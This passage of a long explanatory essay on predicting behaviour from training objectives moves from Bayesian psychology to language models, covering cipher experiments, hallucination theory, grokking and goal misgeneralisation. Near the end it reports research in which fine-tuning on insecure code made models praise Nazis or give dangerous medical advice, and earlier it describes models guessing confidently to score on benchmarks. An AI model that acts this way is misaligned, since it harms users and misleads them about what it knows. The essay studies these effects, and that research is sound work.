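Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argue that psychologists often do something like this. Their title alludes to Gould and Lewontin's complaint about untestable stories in biology. One of their cases is the illusion that objects move more slowly when contrast is low. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained it by assuming a prior that most things move slowly, which an observer should rely on more when the evidence is poor. They admitted that they had no direct evidence for this prior. Other researchers then found that fast objects often seem to move even faster at low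 contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli answered that a prior that rises again at high speeds could account for this.

Theorists can also adjust the goal they assume to fit what people do. Goalkeepers facing a penalty kick save the most shots when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they nearly always jump early. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie suggested that goalkeepers are responding optimally to a different goal, since they feel worse about conceding if they did not jump. Bowers and Davis find this plausible, but they point out that if goalkeepers had waited, psychologists could have called that optimal too.

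Matt Jones and Bradley Love had made a related criticism of Bayesian psychology in 2011. They objected to "Bayesian fundamentalism", their term for building theories from the problem and the environment with hardly any attention to the mechanisms in the brain. The success of such a model is weak evidence for its assumptions, because a different prior and likelihood may fit the same behaviour. Nick Chater and others replied that no such fundamentalists exist. Bowers and Davis doubt this, and quote Anderson's remark that rational analysis "focuses us on what is outside the head rather than what is inside".

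They also object that psychologists rarely compare Bayesian models with simpler ones. A rule of thumb that works well will usually lead to much the same behaviour as the ideal solution, so a close match between a Bayesian model and behaviour cannot show which of the two people use. Which one they use matters a great deal for a theory of how the mind works, but less for predicting what people will do, at least in familiar situations, where both lead to the same prediction.

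The choice of examples may also make the method look more successful than it is. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* argues that Bayesian psychologists have been selective about which tasks they report and which models they use for each. Bowers and Davis mention studies that found people remarkably inefficient at recognising printed words and perceiving motion, compared with an ideal observer. Selective reporting leaves the method's success rate unknown, as with the anecdotes about evolved circuits.

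### The defence, and the cost of thinking

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that Bayesian psychologists use the ideal solution to explain why people behave as they do, and seldom set out to show that people are optimal. The solution follows from how the theorist specifies the problem, so a Bayesian model is a set of claims about which problem people are solving, and experiments can refute those claims. Experiments cannot refute the general approach in this way, but they cannot refute the germ theory of disease either. Scientists judge such frameworks by whether they keep producing models that make successful new predictions.

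Griffiths and colleagues also deny that Bayesian models are unusually flexible. Someone who builds a neural network to imitate human reading has to choose its layout, learning rule and training examples, and often chooses what fits the data. Bayesian modelers make such choices too, but theirs are easier to see because they have to write down the prior and the goal. The reply also cites work in which researchers measured the prior first. In 2006, for example, Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected real distributions of everyday quantities and derived from them what people ought to predict.

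In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (2012), Bowers and Davis say they never claimed that Bayesian models have more freedom than others. They repeat that a good fit does not support the explanation if another prior would fit equally well. One model of word recognition, for instance, used different likelihoods from one version to the next, and its developers accepted that its prior could include whatever the data required. The only constant was therefore the claim that readers are nearly optimal.

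Griffiths and colleagues are right that a model with a stated prior is testable. But predicting behaviour, rather than explaining it afterwards, requires knowing the prior and the goal in advance. Ernst and Banks had measured everything they needed, and Anderson and Schooler had counted words. The prior for slow speeds, however, came from the illusion it was supposed to explain, so it gave no independent reason to expect the illusion.

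Both sides agree that people cannot compute ideal solutions to most real problems. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of smell. We have about 1,000 kinds of receptor and can recognise between 1,000 and 10,000 odours, so an exact calculation over all the combinations would be too large to carry out. They suggest psychologists look for approximate methods that find decent solutions in reasonable time.

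This idea led to resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020. The analyst looks for the best use of limited computing resources, so the third of Anderson's steps has a much larger role. Suppose a person estimates a width by sight, each glance gives an estimate with a variance of 4, and the errors are independent. The average of *n* glances then has a variance of 4/*n*. If glances carried no penalty, an ideal observer would never stop looking. If each glance adds a penalty of 0.25 in the same units, the person should minimise 4/*n* + 0.25*n*, which means stopping after four glances. With a penalty of 0.5, the person should stop after three.

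The example also shows how the old objection returns. A theorist who watches someone stop after three glances can then set the penalty for each glance at 0.5 to fit that behavior. To avoid this, researchers have to measure the penalty or the limitation separately. In a 2024 study using a fast-paced video game, Dimov, Anderson and Betts measured how precise each player's movements were in simple tasks. They then predicted differences in play by assuming that all players made the best choices their own precision allowed.

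### Training a network to find out why

Nobody can work out by hand the ideal solution to a task such as recognising a face in a photograph. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, recommend training a neural network on the task instead. If the network develops a peculiarity that people also have, that peculiarity may result from being good at the task. Kanwisher and colleagues report that this strategy has helped explain behavioural and neural features of human sight and hearing.

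People have particular trouble recognising upside-down faces. Dobs, Kanwisher and others found the same trouble in networks trained to identify faces, but not in networks trained to recognise objects, even those that had also learned to detect faces. A network trained on upside-down faces did worse with upright ones, and a network trained to tell cars apart did worse with upside-down cars. The effect therefore seems to come from learning to tell apart similar things that one nearly always sees the same way up, and not to require anything special about faces.

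The advantage over ordinary rational analysis is that the researchers know the network's objective, because they chose it. They can also change the objective or the examples while keeping the layout the same, which nobody can do with human evolution or childhood. Conclusions about people drawn from the network are less certain, because humans may have the trait for some other reason, and a network may lack it because of its layout rather than its task.

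Bowers has also objected to such comparisons. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 165 Jeffrey Bowers*, he says that a network can predict human responses well and still differ from people in important ways, which only experiments designed to test a particular hypothesis will reveal. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, answer that networks are a language for stating hypotheses about vision. On this view, a network's failure on a test counts against one hypothesis but not against the others. This resembles Griffiths and colleagues' distinction between models and frameworks.

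The two networks that produced the same image of a skull worked very differently inside, which is a reason to take Bowers's worry seriously. The face studies offer stronger evidence, because they vary the training and check whether the trait appears or disappears as a result.

### What the method requires of a network

Kanwisher and colleagues use a network's known objective to learn about people. Researchers can also use the objective to predict the network's own behaviour, as they have done with language models. For example, engineers might train a simple network to estimate a block's width as a weighted sum of one reading from sight and one from touch. If they train it to minimise squared error on blocks of widely varying widths, with the same noise as before, the weights will end up close to 0.8 for sight and 0.2 for touch. Anyone who knows the objective and the noise can therefore predict,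 without looking at the weights, that readings of 10 from sight and 15 from touch will produce an output of about 11.

The prediction depends on knowing which problem the network was actually trained to solve. Engineers are better able to know this than psychologists, because they have the objective in writing and can count what is in the data, whereas psychologists have to guess at both. But engineers can still misdescribe the problem, as the people who evolved the list-sorting program did. If a faulty instrument had recorded every block in the training data as 2 centimetres too wide, a network with an adjustable constant in its sum would learn to add 2. An analyst who thought the network's task was to report the true width would then predict its output wrongly every time.

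The network must also have come close to the best solution. If training stopped when both weights were 0.5, the output would be 12.5. Here the loss would reveal the problem, since it would be 1.25 and the lowest possible loss is 0.8, but for most practical tasks nobody knows the lowest possible loss. A network whose average error is nearly perfect can also still make bad mistakes in rare cases. An error of 10 centimetres on one block in 10,000 adds only 0.01 to the average squared error, so training does little to correct it.

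Finally, the conditions of use have to resemble those of training. Suppose the lights are dim and the variance of sight rises from 1 to 16. An ideal observer who knew this would reverse the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, and estimate 14 from the same two readings. The network will still give 11, because its weights no longer change. We can predict its answer by working out what was best during training, even though that is now a poor solution. Ernst and Banks's observers did change their weights as the image became noisier. A more flexible network could learn to do the same if it trained on both bright and dim scenes and received a reading of the light level.

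## Predicting a language model from its training objective and data

An analyst who knew the objective and the statistics of the blocks could predict the output of the network that estimated a block's width. The objective of a pretrained language model, to give high probability to the next word, is just as well known. But an analyst can predict almost nothing the model will do from that objective alone, although people often cite it as if it settled the matter.

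### What the lowest loss requires

Take a context such as "The professor said that", and consider all the places where it occurs in the kind of text on which a model trains. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of those places where the next word is *x*, and let *q*(*x*) be the probability the model gives to *x*. The average loss in that context splits into two parts:

−Σ *p*(*x*) ln *q*(*x*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) ln *p*(*x*) + Σ *p*(*x*) ln [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)]

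The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the next word is. It does not contain *q*, so training cannot change it. The second term, the divergence between the data and the model, is never negative and is zero only if *q* equals *p* for every word. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

Suppose the next word is "she" 70 per cent of the time and "he" otherwise.

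| Model's probability for "she" | Entropy | Divergence | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.76 |

The best model gives "she" a probability of 0.7, rather than the highest probability it can, because that is how often "she" occurs. If the proportions in the text were reversed, the same objective would favour a model that gives "she" 0.3. The objective would also be the same if the text were in French or consisted of chess moves. "Trained to predict the next word" is therefore mostly a claim about the data, and it is informative only to someone who knows roughly what the data contain.

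The "next" in next-word prediction matters less than it seems to. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words already supplied, whether one starts from the first word or the last. A perfect backward predictor would therefore give every passage the same probability as a perfect forward one. Real networks are imperfect, so order can affect what they learn. But in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and their analysis of errors applies to any model fitted to a distribution of text.

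Knowing the data is not always enough either. Most long contexts occur only once in a training set, so the word that followed accounts for 100 per cent of the continuations. A network that matched those shares exactly would have memorised its training set, which is different from matching the wider body of text it came from. Rare contexts, like rare blocks, have little influence on the average loss. Contexts that never occur have none, and networks that fit the data equally well can treat them differently.

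### How a common word beats the right one

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to use language models' training task, autoregression (predicting each word from the words before it), to predict where the models would fail. They adapted Anderson's rational analysis, with next-word prediction as the goal, internet text as the environment and the network's architecture as the computational limitation. Their main prediction was that probability would affect a model's answers even in tasks where it should be irrelevant.

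One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People use rot-13, with a shift of 13, to hide spoilers in online forums. It turns "owl" into "bjy" and "own" into "bja", so there is never any doubt about which word a message contains. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

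*P*(input | output) × *P*(output)

For someone who knows the cipher perfectly, the first factor is zero for every output except the right one, so it makes no difference how common the right one is. But a network estimates that factor imprecisely, so several outputs remain possible and the second factor helps decide between them.

Suppose the letters "bjy" favour "owl" over "own" by 10 to 1, but the rest of the sentence makes "own" 100 times as probable as "owl" before the letters are considered. Multiplying the odds gives 10 to 1 for "own", the wrong word. If the network had learned the cipher better and the letters favoured "owl" by 1,000 to 1, the odds would be 10 to 1 for the right word. In the experiments, the computer always took the most probable word instead of drawing one at random, so in the first case the model would be wrong every time.

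From this analysis McCoy and colleagues derived three pressures on a model's accuracy:

- **The probability of the output.** Accuracy should be higher when the right answer is a likely piece of text.
- **The probability of the task.** A model that has met few examples of a task will have less precise estimates, so it should do worse than on an equally simple task that is common online.
- **The probability of the input.** Unfamiliar inputs should also cause errors, but less often, because networks can usually handle new inputs that resemble old ones.

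They do not claim that a network multiplies these factors together. As with Ernst and Banks's observers, the calculation describes the behaviour without specifying the mechanism that produces it.

### Ciphers, counting and sorting

The 2023 experiments tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on eleven tasks. To vary the probability of the output, the researchers began with ordinary sentences from a news site. They replaced some words with unlikely ones to make a second set, and shuffled the words of the second set to make a third. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" These are some of GPT-4's results:

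| Task | Favourable condition | Accuracy | Unfavourable condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Rot-13 (common) | about 50% | Rot-2 (rare) | 2% |
| Forming an acronym | From first letters (common) | 76% | From second letters (rare) | 3% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order (common) | 80% | Reverse order (rare) | 32% |
| Multiplying and adding | Celsius to Fahrenheit (common) | 33% | × 7/5, then + 31 (rare) | 0% |
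| Decoding rot-13 | Likely sentence | 51% | Shuffled words | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Likely sentence | 97% | Shuffled words | 53% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | Likely sentence | 83% | Shuffled words | 28% |

Task difficulty does not explain the cipher results. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of messages with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, the shift that Julius Caesar used and that many explanations of ciphers repeat. A shift of 2 is no harder, but it is rare online.

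In a large sample of web text, mentions of alphabetical order were about 150 times as common as mentions of reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, mentions of descending order were only about 1.5 times as common as mentions of ascending order. Sorting numbers is therefore a good control, because the analysis predicts a much smaller difference in accuracy between the two directions. GPT-4 sorted 82 per cent of the number lists correctly in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order.

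In the counting task, GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the right number was in web text (a rank correlation of 0.84 for lists of words) than with how large it was (0.70), the more obvious source of difficulty. Given 29 letters to count, it answered 30. The researchers also compared common numbers with their immediate neighbours, so that size was the same on average, and GPT-4 was still more accurate on the common numbers.

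The mistakes are the most specific evidence. When McCoy and colleagues encoded "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4's answer ended in "own". Both models gave the likely version more often than the right one when a single odd word appeared in an otherwise likely sentence. GPT-4 could hardly decode messages with a shift of 10, and it answered one of them with Hamlet's "To be or not to be". When the letters provide almost no evidence, the answer depends on prior probability, which is high for famous quotations.

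As predicted, GPT-4 also did better when English was the output rather than the input. It got 51 per cent right when decoding rot-13 into English but only 21 per cent when encoding English into rot-13, even though both tasks shift each letter by 13 places in a 26-letter alphabet and are therefore the same operation.

Some results did not fit the predictions. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the web sample, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not published, may have contained a different mixture of documents from the web sample. In two of four counting tests, the models did slightly better with the less probable inputs. As predicted, GPT-4 did better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit. But a vague opening sentence that added no information also helped,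 which McCoy and colleagues had not predicted.

One kind of error shows that the prior we need for prediction is how likely a sentence is to follow the particular prompt, not simply how common the sentence is. GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a political decision as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time". "Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", but it is likely in a conversation about ciphers, and the prompt contained an explanation of one.

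McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The pattern mostly held wherever a model could do the task. Claude 3 was the main exception. It decoded some rare shift ciphers well, although it still did best with a shift of 13, and the probability of the output had no significant effect on its accuracy on the acronym task.

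### A model that reasons before it answers

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason through a problem at length before answering. Users could not see the reasoning, but OpenAI reported how many tokens it took. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran some of the same tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

o1 was far better than GPT-4 at the rare tasks. It formed 100 per cent of first-letter acronyms and 99.9 per cent of second-letter ones correctly, while GPT-4 got only 3 per cent of the second-letter ones right. Scores this high could hardly show an effect of frequency, so the researchers made two tasks harder. When all the words to be sorted began with "i", o1 was substantially better at putting them in alphabetical order than in reverse order. It was equally good at decoding rot-12 and rot-13 when the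 answer was a likely sentence, but less good at rot-12 when the answer was an unlikely one.

The probability of the output mattered even without such changes. On the cipher task, o1's accuracy fell from 92 per cent for the most likely answers to 47 per cent for the least likely. In all four tasks tested, it also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. It used far more tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although its accuracy was nearly the same on both. For three of the other pairs of common and rare task variants, it used almost equal numbers of tokens.

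McCoy and colleagues suggest two causes. The model generates its reasoning word by word, so likely text has an advantage at every step, and it may also be more likely to produce lines of reasoning that end in a plausible answer. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) had already reported evidence for the first cause in models that write out their steps while decoding shift ciphers. Shift ciphers are useful here because the number of steps depends on the size of the shift, while how often that shift appears online depends on other things, such as which shift Caesar used. Probability affected the answers there too, but the models also showed signs of genuine reasoning.

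Models have improved so much since o1 that those of 2025 and 2026 may decode all of these messages correctly. The effect could still exist, because an unusual task can be harder for a model even when it gets the answer right, as the acronyms show. A test of a current model should therefore count reasoning tokens and use tasks on which the model still makes mistakes.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

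Language models can also pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used rational analysis to predict how small networks of the same general type as language models would learn in context.

In the simplest of the three tasks, a computer picks one of a fixed set of urns at random and draws balls from it, putting each ball back. The network receives the colours drawn so far and predicts the next one. There are two sensible strategies. A memorising predictor assumes that the urn is one of those used in training and works out which. A generalising predictor assumes that the urn could contain any mixture and relies on the colours drawn so far.

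Suppose training used two urns, one with 80 per cent red balls and one with 20 per cent, and the prompt shows 55 red balls and 45 blue ones. The memorising predictor works out which urn the balls came from. Each extra red ball favours the first urn by 4 to 1, and there are ten more red balls than blue, so the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, and it predicts red with probability 0.8. The generalising predictor, if it starts with all mixtures equally likely, predicts red with probability (55 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 0.55. Every training sequence comes from one of the two urns, so the memorising predictor has the lower loss in training.

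Someone who knew only the objective and the data would thus expect a network to memorise. Yet with a moderate number of urns, the networks began by generalising and switched to memorising later. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by adding two assumptions, that networks favour simple solutions and that the evidence from training accumulates ever more slowly. On their account, a network's output is a weighted average of the two predictors. The logarithm of the odds for memorising is

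*γN*<sup>1−*α*</sup>Δ*L* − *C*

Here *N* is the number of training steps, Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is, and *C* is a penalty for its greater complexity, since it has to store every urn. The constants *γ* and *α* describe how fast the network learns. At first the penalty is larger, and the network generalises. As *N* grows, the first term overtakes the penalty, and the network switches to memorising. If 1 − *α* is 0.5, *γ*Δ*L* is 0.1 and *C* is 10, the two terms are equal after 10,000 steps. Doubling *C* to 20 moves the switch to 40,000 steps, so a larger set of urns can delay the switch more than proportionally.

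The researchers estimated the complexity of each predictor by compressing its code and data, and fitted only three numbers to the networks' outputs (*α*, *γ* and one that sets how heavily complexity counts). They then predicted outputs under conditions they had not used for fitting, without looking at the weights. Across many variations of the urn task, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs averaged 0.97, and the other two tasks gave similarly good results. As predicted, the switch to memorising came disproportionately later as the number of urns grew, although the last two observed switches departed from the predicted curve. Wider networks memorised more, as if complexity counted less heavily for them.

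Bowers and Davis might object that a theorist can call any behaviour optimal by adding a suitable penalty. The objection is weaker here because three fitted numbers had to account for 11 training runs at many stages. But the networks were small, the tasks were artificial, and there were only two plausible strategies. The fitted formula also covers only sequences from the training urns. A chatbot's prompt could support a great many strategies, and nobody could list and compress them all.

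### Why models guess

In one of the tests from 2023, the input did matter a lot. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99 per cent of the public figures whose names appeared most often online and 23 per cent of those whose names appeared least often. A name doesn't reveal a birthday, so a model can only get it from training. But GPT-4 could have declined to answer. Instead, it gave a birthday for Jacques Hanegraaf, a little-known Dutchman, that was wrong by about four weeks.

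Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces them even if every sentence in the training data is true. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can be used to take this test, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible falsehoods. If *m* is the share of statements misclassified in this way, the share of errors in the text that the model generates is at least

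2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that *δ* is small after pretraining. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the middle term is about 0.003. If *m* is 0.15 and *δ* is 0.02, at least 28 per cent of the birthdays the model generates will be wrong.

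The formula would not help much if we had no idea of *m*, but we can learn something about it from the data. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to recognise words it has rarely seen, and misspellings are uncommon. Birthdays follow no pattern, and if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the analysis implies that the model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning is that the share of facts seen only once is a good estimate of how many more were never seen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already derived a similar bound for arbitrary facts.

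OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know" or by only reciting its training data. Such a model would be a poor model of the text, but later training could teach a model to abstain.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, argues that such training has only partly succeeded because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right then expects 0.1 points from guessing and 0 from abstaining, so it should always guess. The paper proposes taking points away for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. If it loses three, the chance has to be above 75 per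 cent.

Here the scoring rule supports a prediction almost by itself, whatever the questions are about, because a rule that never penalises wrong answers favours guessing over abstaining whenever the model is uncertain. The pretraining objective could not support a prediction this way because its optimum is to copy the data. But a benchmark is not necessarily a training objective, and it may affect a model only because developers keep the versions that score well. In that case, the prediction takes what Vermaas and colleagues call the intentional selector stance. When developers use right-or-wrong scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, the same reasoning applies directly.

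Vempala calls this work entirely theoretical, though Kalai and colleagues do give examples. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. Its three attempts were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. This fits the theory, but it is a single question and cannot show whether pretraining or the later scoring caused the error. A better test would be to train two copies of one model, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without. Hallucination has persisted through several generations of models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) still found it in the best ones.

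### Were these predictions, and would a rival make them too?

The 2023 paper on ciphers contains both the derivation and the results, so readers cannot check which came first. McCoy and colleagues also chose tasks on which they expected models to struggle. That is reasonable for comparing common and rare conditions, but it doesn't show how often probability causes errors in ordinary use. The later tests are better evidence of foresight, because the three pressures had been published before anyone outside Anthropic and OpenAI could try Claude 3 or o1.

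Testing o1 was a weak test of the theory because almost any outcome would have fitted it. Before reporting the results, the paper explains that training for reasoning might remove the effects, but that the remaining next-word training might preserve them. To predict how strong the effects would be, the researchers would have needed to know how much of each kind of training o1 had received, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

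Rival accounts predict some of the same results. McCoy and colleagues concede that any system that models the distribution of text would be sensitive to the probability of its output, and that any statistical learner would do better at familiar tasks. The experiments therefore give more support to predicting a model's behavior from its training data than to the idea that predicting the *next* word has special effects. People show some of these effects too. For example, readers of "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often take it to mean that the daughter received the candle. Nobody gave people the cipher tests, so the experiments do not establish that the models' errors are unlike people's.

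In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) propose an explanation of hallucination based on active inference, a neuroscience theory that brains work to reduce the difference between what they expect and what they sense. A person senses one place at one time, while a language model's training text is more like overheard conversations that switch every few minutes between years and speakers, some of whom are telling stories. A system that has to predict such text with little context must allow for the possibility that it describes a fictional world, so we should expect the system to produce falsehoods.

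Both accounts predict hallucination, so its existence does not favour either, but they differ in detail. Kulveit and colleagues suggest presenting training documents in a more stable and systematic context, which should do little to prevent errors about a birthday that appears only once. Kalai and colleagues' account implies that errors will be concentrated on arbitrary and rarely mentioned facts, as they were in the birthday test, and that penalising wrong guesses will reduce them.

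The training-based analysis also predicted GPT-4's failures better than GPT-4 did. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the difficulty, from 1 to 10, of fifteen counting, swapping and cipher questions it had already failed. It rated all fifteen as 1.

### When later training changes the objective

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had gone through further training before the cipher tests. McCoy and colleagues left that stage out of their analysis, reasoning that next-word prediction makes up most of the training. The results suggest that this was a fair approximation for those models. It was less accurate for o1, which scored about as well on the rare tasks as on the common ones until the researchers made the tasks harder.

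Even a short training stage can change a model's behaviour a great deal if its objective conflicts with what the model has already learned. For example, pretraining rewards calibration, which means giving each answer a probability that matches how often it is right, but a score that counts only right answers does not. Kalai and Vempala note that later training tends to reduce hallucinations and also makes models less well calibrated. Someone who judged a finished chatbot by its pretraining objective would therefore trust its probabilities too much.

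A later stage of training may not erase the effects of an earlier one. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems rewards right answers, so it should improve cipher decoding. But if nearly all of those answers are likely sentences, it does little to weaken the model's earlier preference for likely sentences. We can then expect that preference to survive mainly where the right answer is unlikely, which is where o1 did worst. This explanation came after the result, but one could test it by adding many problems with unlikely answers to the later training. If it is right, they should narrow the performance gap between likely and unlikely answers more than the same number of ordinary problems would.

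## Predicting a network from what it has learned

The predictions about ciphers and birthdays worked because the tests resembled the models' training text. When an input differs from the training data in a way that training never tested, researchers have to find out what the network has learned by trying it on new inputs or looking inside it.

### One training set, many functions

The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

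1. Many learned functions fit the same training data equally well.
2. Some of these functions give different outputs for inputs outside the data.
3. The training objective scores only outputs on the training data, so it favours none of these functions over the others.
4. The objective and the data therefore do not settle what the network will do with those other inputs.

Many functions can fit the same training examples. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on modular addition, which wraps round as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Their numbers wrapped round at 113, so there were 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the networks trained on 30 per cent of them. That left about 8,939 sums, and a function could give any of 113 answers to each. The number of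 functions that agree with every training example is therefore 113<sup>8,939</sup>, which has more than 18,000 digits, and only one of these functions is modular addition.

Real networks can fit data that contain no pattern. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, cite experiments in which networks memorised random labels for millions of examples. But training reaches very few of the functions that would fit the data. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesises that only two families of solutions matter in modular addition, one that memorises the training sums and one that works for all sums.

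Nanda and colleagues' networks soon answered every training sum correctly but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, their accuracy on the remaining sums rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking". The data and the objective stayed the same throughout.

The change depended on weight decay, the penalty on large weights, because the general solution needs smaller weights than the memorised one. Networks trained without weight decay or some similar restraint never made the change. An analyst who knew this could have predicted that the networks would eventually learn to add. Inductive bias helps with prediction by narrowing down the functions that fit, as it did for the network with two inputs that always agreed.

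In principle, inductive bias and the training data together determine exactly what a network learns. Training is a calculation, and the architecture, the optimiser, the starting weights and the examples in their order fix the final weights. But nobody can work out the result without doing the training. Researchers know only rough tendencies in advance, such as a preference for simple solutions, and these are often not enough to predict which of two particular functions a network will learn.

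The argument also counts against using a network's training objective to rule out other goals. In *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, Bonard (2024) responds to the claim that GPT-3 had no goals beyond completing text. He replies that training may have given it intermediate goals, such as working out what a writer meant to communicate, because these helped it complete text.

### The coin at the end of the level

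CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it and rewarded them only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as though it had a different goal.

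"Get the coin", "move right" and "go to the wall" all earned the same reward in training. Like the frog's small dark moving things, the right-hand end had always coincided with what counted as success. To find out which goal best described the agents, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agents could pass through. The agents reached this wall 114 times, and each time they went through it and kept moving right.

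The training method also produced a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come and helps train the component that chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin did not discernibly change them. The same reward and levels had therefore taught the two components to follow different things.

When just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents became far more likely to pursue the coin in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to find coins everywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, but those agents kept using its usual location in the top right corner as a guide until the cheese could appear over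 quite a large region during training.

The agents' success rate alone would have been misleading, because an agent that runs to the right often bumps into the coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

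Someone might have predicted these results from inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback, and running right is plausibly simpler than recognising a coin. The prediction is much harder in another of their experiments, where agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Before the test, a general preference for simple solutions would not have helped much, because it was unclear whether colour or shape was simpler for this network. Someone who has seen the result can reasonably expect similar agents to follow colour rather than shape.

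### Fine-tuning on insecure code

The same problem arises when developers fine-tune a language model, that is, train a finished model a little further on a narrow set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The fine-tuning data contained no such statements.

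The answers in the data would fit a model that had learned to write insecure code, but also one that had learned to harm users generally. Developers who knew only that they were training a model to predict code would have had little reason to expect it to learn to harm users generally. Fine-tuning on other narrow data has similar effects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on narrow data about medicine, finance or sports gave misaligned answers to between 27 and 35 per cent of prompts outside those subjects.

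How often this appears to happen depends on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that Betley and colleagues' rate of 20 per cent comes from eight questions selected because the answers were interesting. The rate of 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance is the better guide to how the model behaves.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. They then trained 12 open models, each with two random seeds. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became broadly misaligned both times, and three more did so once. The insecure code alone therefore does not determine whether a model becomes malicious.

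The researchers also tested versions of the models saved during fine-tuning. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93 per cent of the skill of writing insecure code after 8 of 40 steps, while its other answers remained about as well aligned as those of a copy trained on secure code. Those other answers became much less aligned over the remaining steps, so two versions from the same run performed nearly equally well on the task but behaved very differently elsewhere. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping fine-tuning early, which on average preserved 93 per cent of what the models had learned about the task.

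### Same answers, different instructions

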